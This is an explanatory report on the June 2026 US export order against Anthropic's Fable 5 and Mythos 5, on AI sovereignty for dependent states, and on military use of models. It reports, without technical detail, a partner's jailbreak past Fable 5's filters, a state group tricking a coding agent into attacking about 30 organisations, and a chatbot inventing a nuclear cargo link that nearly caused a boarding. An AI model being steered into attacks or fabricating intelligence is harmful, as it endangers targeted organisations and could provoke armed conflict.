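The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Rozenshtein argues that model weights fit this scheme best because they are the technology itself. But Lutnick named the models themselves and did not say which other items they were needed to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time the department had treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

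Mayer Brown accepts that the finding about military intelligence had some factual support, given what these models could reportedly do in a cyberattack. But the firm knew of no precedent for using that finding to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The rule was written for the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, and it was now applied to people such as a Canadian accountant who asked Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet.

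### Is using a model an export?

A company makes a *deemed export* when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the weights probably receives technology in this sense, but an ordinary user works with the model remotely and never receives the weights.

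BIS had long held that this kind of remote use was not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that customers could use cloud software without triggering export controls if they received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

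The department's best reply may be *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, selling them resembles exporting the technology. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the regulations still exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. The analogy is useful but imperfect, because distilling a model's abilities may be much easier than recovering source code.

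Rozenshtein also raised the theory that some individual answers are controlled technology. Instructions for a cyberattack, for example, might be information needed to use a controlled hacking tool. That would support a ban on certain answers. To justify a ban on all use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, which is the factual point the two sides disputed.

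In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to address the same gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is some evidence of that, but Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already claims.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which discusses the published text, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". On either view, the order was easier to defend as applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers than to its far more numerous foreign customers.

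### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had tried a narrower control in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which also capped chip exports to many countries, added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the export-control list. Biden had earlier used the same threshold for compulsory reports on training. Companies would have needed a licence to send the listed weights to most of the world, but not to let foreigners use the models over the internet.

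| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Published regulation | Private letter to one company |
| Models covered | Closed models above 10^26 operations | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| What needed a licence | Transfer of the weights | Any access by a foreign person |
| Close allies | Exemption for companies based in 18 allied countries | No exemption |
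| Fate | Withdrawn in May 2025, before companies had to comply | Withdrawn after 18 days |

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the control list had no entry for AI models that the administration could use against Anthropic. According to the Harvard essay, this is one reason Lutnick relied on provisions that fit the case poorly.

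### The case for the order

The argument for the order starts with the model's abilities. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, which the company was offering to the public, is the same model with filters. When a credible partner that had invested in Anthropic showed a way past those filters, officials had to judge within days whether it was the first sign of a larger weakness, and a published regulation takes months. They could lift an order if the alarm proved false, but they could not undo an attack that happened while they waited.

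Remote access had already helped a foreign state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked Anthropic's commercial coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work and broke into a small number of them. The hackers did not need a copy of the weights, so a control on weights alone would not have stopped them. The episode also helps explain a worldwide ban, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Germany or Singapore.

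Anthropic's own statements also helped the government. The company had called the first Mythos model too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that calls its product a weapon in every announcement should expect officials to believe it, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models for cyber and other risks, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under rules that protect companies from arbitrary decisions.

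This argument is strongest for a short emergency pause. It does less to explain why Fable 5 stayed off for more than two weeks, or why officials restricted access by citizenship. An American criminal in Ohio could have used the same jailbreak, and the order would have allowed Anthropic to keep serving him.

### Objections

Many critics complained that nobody could tell what the rule was. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 sets for emerging technologies. Kessler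 told the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because "is informed" letters do not follow the same process as licence decisions. His answer addressed section 744.22 but left open whether the department met the conditions of the other provision Lutnick cited.

The lack of a standard matters because every model has weaknesses. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now switch off an American model every time someone finds a flaw. Mayer Brown points to a more orderly approach, in which BIS could use a temporary category on its control list to publish the technical thresholds that worry it, so that all developers could tell whether their models crossed them.

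Some suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. They could cite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. There is also evidence against this suspicion. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, though in response to a government request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received.

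The order made no exception for allies. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, sees a conflict between the order and the administration's campaign to persuade other countries to build on American AI. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it absurd that the same administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China.

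The rule on foreign staff may have worked against the order's purpose. Rozenshtein points out that it could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected it to push Chinese-born researchers in American labs to return to China.

Others doubt that export controls can contain this technology. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot use them to stop frontier AI from spreading, and Girnus recalled the failed American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. The encryption comparison is limited because anyone with a copy of an encryption program could pass it on, whereas Anthropic kept the only authorised copies of Fable 5 and could switch it off in an evening. The comparison fits open-weight models better, but the order did not address them.

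### The lawsuit and the missing rule

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. It had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5, which it had been able to use for only three days. Legion claimed a contractual right to the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the model's answers were "informational materials", a category Congress has protected from some emergency trade controls. It asked the judge to cancel the order.

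Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. As far as public reports show, no court has ruled in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* on whether the order was lawful. Federal courts normally decide only live disputes, so the withdrawal made a ruling less likely. Legion could reply that stopping the challenged conduct does not always end a case if the defendant remains free to resume it.

No general export rule for AI models appears to have followed by December 2026. Kessler told the House in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases, and cited the voluntary scheme of 2 June as the framework for now. When a member asked how the government could get the next company to cooperate, he said developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

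## What can countries do that depend on another state's models?

The June order cut off access to Fable 5 for businesses and governments in allied countries that had no say in the decision and no domestic model of the same quality. All dependent states share this problem, but their options vary with what they get from abroad. A ban on new chips would take years to do harm, whereas work that relies on a foreign model stops the day the account is closed.

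### Dependence by layer

Chips are the most concentrated layer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Even the United States relies on TSMC's factories and on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML.

Most of these chips end up in American data centres. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Washington research institute CNAS, puts the two countries' combined share at 90%, based on May 2025 data about large clusters. Chinese companies own less than China hosts. Epoch AI's *Introducing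 the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts their share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

The location of AI supercomputers matters less as long as their owners will rent to anyone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of them remotely through cloud services.

| Layer | What happens if the supplier cuts a country off |
|---|---|
| Chips | Installed chips keep running, but the country cannot add or replace them |
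| Data centres abroad | Rented computing power stops |
| Weights | Downloaded copies keep working, but no newer versions arrive |
| Hosted access | Use stops within hours |
| Skilled people | Nobody can adapt, test or repair the systems the country has |

Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, distinguishes strong AI sovereignty, in which every input is domestic, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some inputs. No country has strong sovereignty, and Frazier considers the shortage of skilled people perhaps the greatest obstacle to independence.

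### The security argument

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and programmers fixed it before attackers could exploit it. A country falls behind if its enemies have such tools and its defenders don't. The June order showed that another government can take these tools away in days.

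Most states cannot train their own replacement for another state's models. The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold each year since 2020, and on that trend a run will cost over $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2% of US GDP.

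Grogan thinks the cost barrier to training a model is largely an illusion, because the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its R1 model for under $6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, so it understates what a newcomer would pay. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability does fall quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed about every eight months, so a determined state can match last year's models. For example, CNAS reports that a South Korean group led by SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights) in about 73 days, on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips.

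### The chokepoint effect

Woodward and Rogoyski take their account of how states use such dependence from work published in 2019 by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*, or watch what passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect*. One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative through which banks send most international payment instructions. When SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European sanctions, those banks could barely trade abroad.

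In AI, the hub is a handful of models and the cloud services that run them. Companies that used Fable 5 through other firms' cloud platforms lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. The panopticon effect also applies, since a foreign ministry that drafts its negotiating position on a hosted American model may be showing that position to an American company.

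The comparison with SWIFT has limits. Farrell and Newman describe states that pressure others to get something from them, whereas Lutnick demanded nothing of the allies, and his order also cut off American customers. A customer can also replace one model with another far more easily than a bank can replace SWIFT. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to resist cut-offs, though that did not prevent the one in June.

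Woodward and Rogoyski also concede that the danger from losing frontier models is "prospective rather than immediate", which weakens their security argument for now. Most successful intrusions still result from basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A hospital that has not installed last year's security updates gains little from a model that finds new flaws. They suspect the immediate problem is that models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them, in which case a better model would add to the backlog. They add that defenders can use weaker models for much of their routine work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code.

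Their argument therefore applies best to national cyber agencies and the makers of widely used software, who look for unreported flaws. For other organisations, the authors say basic security almost certainly provides more protection per pound today than training models.

### The options and their costs

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a portfolio of cheaper measures. The dollar figures below are their rough orders of magnitude.

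| Option | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access | Concessions to the producer state | A later government can break the promise |
| Running models on home soil | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The chips, and often the cloud software, are American |
| Adapting open-weight models | Under $10 million per model, plus machines to run it | Developers may stop publishing |
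| Pooled regional capability | Billions, shared among members | Slow, and still reliant on imported chips |
| Training and keeping talent | Tens of millions of dollars a year, including a testing body | Trained people emigrate |

A good access agreement would require published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, an exemption for allies and a remedy if access stops. Frazier would go further and require a state to justify withholding a technology, rather than requiring others to justify their access to it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that some countries are already seeking legal arrangements for assured access. Washington has an export programme to offer them, under which American companies sell chips, models and cloud services abroad as a package; it opened for applications in April 2026, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty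 Solution* (2026).

Countries may have to make large concessions for access. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. A contract with a developer does not help if the developer's own government forbids it to deliver. Promises between governments are safer but may not last. The 18 allies that the Biden administration favoured in January 2025 were not exempt from the order to Anthropic 17 months later.

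Running models at home protects a country against the sudden loss of a hosted service and keeps sensitive requests inside the country. But the machines are rarely independent of the United States. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign" AI cloud, which has a budget of $3.54 billion, uses Oracle's cloud and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia supplies 45% of the government-backed infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) observes that chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure stay under American control even when the building is abroad. This control matters most where an American company operates the facility. A government that runs its own chips would at least have time to react if new deliveries stopped, since the chips it already had would keep working.

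Small states can afford more computing power if they pool their money. The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion through its InvestAI programme, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. But Colossus 2, the American data centre that trains Elon Musk's models, already has about 550,000 chips. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry, and the EU will import the chips.

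Spending on people helps with every other option, because a country needs engineers to judge and run whatever models it can get. Those engineers may leave for better pay and bigger computers abroad. This drain may be easing, as Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States.

### How safe is the open-weight option?

An open-weight model is the only option on the list that no government can switch off once a country has a copy. Even the United States values this kind of fallback. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers.

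Most governments that adapt a foreign model have started from an American one. Meta's Llama models are the base of 14 of the 25 national projects that disclose their base model. But CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that Chinese models, which were largely absent before 2025, now appear in six countries' projects. Alibaba's Qwen is the base of projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates.

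Chinese companies publish these models by choice. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June order that nobody should count on commercial developers to keep doing so, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Alibaba already keeps its best model, Qwen4-Max, closed. Other companies may do the same to increase their revenue, since a company that gives away its weights has less to sell, and China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Beijing could also order companies to stop publishing their models, for instance after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets.

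It is just as uncertain whether the United States will keep tolerating Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026, reports that Washington was considering restrictions on them divided American companies. The Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and member companies to oppose limits on publication as such. It accepted stricter rules for models that a company in a hostile country operates remotely, but not for public weights that Americans run on their own machines. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite case in Washington that same week.

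An American ban on an open model could affect users in Nairobi even if copies remained on servers there, because few customers run the largest open models themselves. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run it. Most users therefore rent it from a specialised cloud provider, often an American one that would have to obey the ban. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights locally, keep enough chips to run them, and regularly practise switching from the hosted model to the local one. This would preserve service after a cut-off, with some loss of quality, particularly on cyber tasks, where Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models.

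Some governments avoid foreign weights altogether. CNAS counted 21 national models trained from scratch by June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. It found that fear of being cut off was driving the growth. All of these models lag far behind the frontier, but they can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the Swiss model Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

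### The United Kingdom's portfolio

Britain is an example of what a rich dependent state can achieve. It has strong universities and respected cyber agencies but no frontier developer of its own. Google DeepMind started in London, but the American company Alphabet owns it, and DeepMind's best models are American products.

The British government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of calculations per second) within a year of the plan's launch in January 2025, mostly because of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. In April 2026 the government's Sovereign AI Unit launched a £500 million fund for domestic firms. A £750 million national supercomputer is due in 2030. A group of British companies is using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, which they planned to release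 in late 2026.

Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The programme gives Britain machines to run and adapt other people's models, and officials who can test them, but it did not help keep Fable 5 available in June. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic. The AI Security Institute may help with that, because it already evaluates models jointly with its American counterpart and so has something Washington wants.

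### Reactions to the June order

The European Commission objected within two days, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and called the episode another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Anthropic's chief executive met G7 leaders the same week. On 7 July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, in which it acknowledged that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who can have them. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, read the plan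 as an admission that writing rules for AI had not given Europe control of the technology.

European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", in which European countries would invest jointly in models and chips as they once did to create the aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replied that Europe could not build a competitor to Fable 5. He proposed tying access contracts to investment in data centres and backing them with credible trade threats.

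To make such threats credible, Judith Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* calls for a coalition of middle powers that each control part of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands with ASML and South Korea with its memory chips. Dada also wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 5% to 20% within five years, partly by hosting American data centres in return for guaranteed access. The coalition would be hard to hold together, because each member would have to risk its best export to help the others. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over where they go.

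Companies have reacted more calmly than governments. Francesca Musiani of France's national research centre said in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European businesses still put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty.

Other countries were already moving in this direction. CNAS counted 41 new government-backed projects in the first half of 2026, including the first from Egypt, Ghana and Pakistan. The order came only in mid-June, so it cannot have prompted most of them.

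### Does withholding a technology work?

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods anyway, and programmers shared free software. In 1995, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book because the rules did not cover books. People abroad later scanned the pages to recover the code. The US government had dropped most of the controls by 2000.

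Satellite navigation is a closer parallel for hosted models, because the provider keeps the equipment that users depend on. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to restore GLONASS. The three projects cost tens of billions of dollars in total. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that Europe went ahead despite decades of alliance with Washington, because no assurance was ever fully credible.

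The GPS case helps explain why allies want their own AI, but it is less useful for predicting whether they will succeed. Galileo offered its first services in 2016, more than 15 years after Europe began planning it, and was still useful because the job of a navigation satellite had hardly changed. AI changes much faster, so a model that took 15 years to match Fable 5 would be obsolete by the time it was released.

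The controls on advanced chips that the United States has imposed on China since October 2022 give more direct evidence about delay. China responded by trying to make its own chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. Despite the controls, Chinese developers trained Kimi K3.

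The controls therefore slowed China's chip supply but also spurred its effort to replace American chips. The case for denying allies a hosted model is weaker, because Washington was not trying to slow them down. Cutting them off gives them the same reason to look elsewhere, and the quickest alternative to a closed American model is often an open Chinese one. CNAS argues that no country, even a close ally, will accept complete dependence on American AI, and advises Washington to make access more predictable.

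## What do armed forces and intelligence agencies use proprietary models for?

American armed forces and intelligence agencies have more reliable access to frontier models than any ally does. They use the models largely to sort recordings, documents and images before staff review them, because governments collect more than their staff can go through. This use becomes more dangerous when commanders act on a model's findings without time to check them.

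### From intercepted calls to software flaws

Analysts need intercepted calls and messages translated before they can judge them. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national-security agencies. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security*, the company improved the models' command of languages important to the agencies and made them "refuse less" when handling classified material. Translation software can make dangerous mistakes. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press in 2025 that the Arabic word for the grip of a grenade launcher also means "payment". In one case the software mistranslated the word, and the person checking the translation at first missed the error.

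Analysts also use AI to read images. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage that people had been examining frame by frame. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, wrote that Maven recognised objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. In 2024, Army officers gave Bloomberg a similar figure for Maven and said that soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time.

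Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs. It combines satellite images, sensor data and reports about enemy and friendly forces on one screen. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calls it "essentially an overlay" in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Maven can also propose targets, compare the aircraft and weapons available, and offer a commander several plans. A built-in language model lets staff ask questions in ordinary English.

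Agencies that defend or attack computer networks use models to find software flaws. Within 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, according to tests from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. A full attempt cost about £65. The centre also found that current models generate a lot of activity on a network, which makes them fairly easy to detect.

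### Where a model can err on the way to a strike

The military calls the process from spotting a target to destroying it the *kill chain*. A model can introduce a mistake at several points in this process, or pass on a mistake that people made earlier.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellites, drones and intercepts supply raw data | The data are old or incomplete |
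| Detection | Software marks vehicles, buildings and other objects | It takes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher |
| Fusion | The system matches each object with databases and other reports | It repeats an outdated entry, or lacks a correction stored elsewhere |
| Proposal | The system ranks possible targets, and a language model may summarise the evidence | The summary overstates the evidence or invents a link |
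| Planning | The system matches targets with aircraft and weapons | It leaves out a risk to civilians that nobody entered |
| Decision | A commander approves or rejects the strike | The commander has little time and trusts the list |

Having a human make the final decision protects civilians only if that person has time to question the earlier steps and can see the evidence behind them.

### Maven in the Iran war

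The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the air force officer Patricia Brennan writes that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. She describes Maven as the centre of the effort, with Claude as an extra layer of reasoning inside it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the US command for the Middle East, said publicly that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans made the final decision on what to strike.

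Some of the gains protected American crews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the air force's special operations, said that AI had "saved a lot of aircraft", according to *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026). He said intelligence about threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach the cockpit and now takes two or three seconds. This is a more convincing benefit than a high count of targets, because a warning that arrives half an hour late is of little use to a pilot. It is still a commander's own assessment, without published data.

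Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats the claim that 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares an exercise with a real war. Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven had performed in Iran.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. Weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of an American Tomahawk. No published inquiry has established what role AI played. Pentagon investigators submitted their report in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not released it by late November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's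 Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The known details come from unnamed people familiar with the investigation.

They told reporters that the American targeting database still listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images had shown walls between the school and the military compound by 2017. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Other staff reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the entry.

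Officials involved in the inquiry also told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven. These staff expected the software to flag old or conflicting intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school.

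Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the inquiry also found that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target preparation that used to take hours. According to the same article, the Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. If these accounts are right, the original mistake was an outdated record, faster preparation left people less time to notice it, and some of them assumed that the software would catch it.

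A UN-backed fact-finding mission separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That conclusion reportedly rests on the attack's indiscriminate nature and does not assign a role to AI. The White House dismissed the body that received the report, and Trump has said he does not think the United States was to blame.

### A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship

Minab involved an old error in a database, but four unnamed sources told CNN about another case that spring in which a chatbot made the error. An analyst at the US special operations command for the Pacific asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, so commanders saw nothing unusual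 about it.

American forces in the Middle East prepared to board the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. One source said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to its questions.

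Human review prevented the boarding, but only at the last stage. A label identifying AI-written analysis would have alerted readers earlier. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the services had no common standard for catching them.

### New models on classified networks

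The Pentagon depended on Claude for its classified work until its dispute with Anthropic over limits on use. In May 2026 it made agreements with other AI companies to run their models on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved away from Anthropic by 10 September, and that Maven had switched months earlier. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

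Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He gave no figures for accuracy. Users can easily tell whether a model is fast, but they may never learn that it misread a report. Error rates measured with Claude inside Maven would not apply to Claude's replacements, so the Pentagon would have to retest Maven each time it changed the model.

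Office use of AI has advanced less than the combat claims might suggest. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, recently added ChatGPT and Grok. One official told Vincent anonymously that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect a model to an inbox. Another official found AI useful enough to make the whole team run its work through a model before presenting it.

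### The NSA's tests of Mythos

American intelligence agencies tested Anthropic's Mythos model on some of their most sensitive systems as part of Project Glasswing. Senator Mark Warner made the strongest public claim, telling a Senate hearing on 11 June that the model had needed only hours to get into nearly every classified American system. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, as his source.

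An unnamed official gave a narrower account in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), saying that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. This matters because an attacker may need days to turn a flaw into a working intrusion, or another defence may block it. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. It is unclear from either account how much access the testers gave the model at the start, which would strongly affect the result.

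Other models may be able to do similar work. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were arguing against the June export order, so they had a reason to play down any advantage Mythos had, but many of them also used competing models for security work.

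*Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (Reuters, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 23 June that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during the government's dispute with Anthropic. By August the agency could use it despite the Pentagon's ban. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that senior NSA officials defended the exception, saying that losing Mythos would make it much harder to find and repair flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. Current and former officials also said that tests were under way of whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". These anonymous accounts describe tests and do not establish that the NSA has used Mythos in a real attack.

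### What the Chinese army buys and studies

Evidence on the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes mainly from tenders, patents and research papers, because China has not described its use of AI in combat. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups remained major suppliers, but most of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were newer types of supplier that reported no state ownership. This suggests that Xi's policy of military-civil fusion has opened the market to civilian firms, although secret contracts may follow a different pattern.

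One of the PLA's main interests is using AI for intelligence work. The security company Recorded Future concluded in *Artificial Eyes* (2025) that the PLA had probably adapted both foreign and domestic language models to process intelligence, and that it had moved quickly to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025. The tasks in the PLA's patents and papers resemble American ones, such as extracting events from public sources and drafting assessments. Chinese military writers also warn that a model can invent facts and that an enemy could plant false material for it to find.

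A team at Xi'an Technological University said that its DeepSeek-based planning system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours, Reuters reported in October 2025. The state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support tasks on its own. Research papers and trade displays show interest and some technical skill, but they do not show that soldiers can rely on these systems when an enemy jams their sensors.

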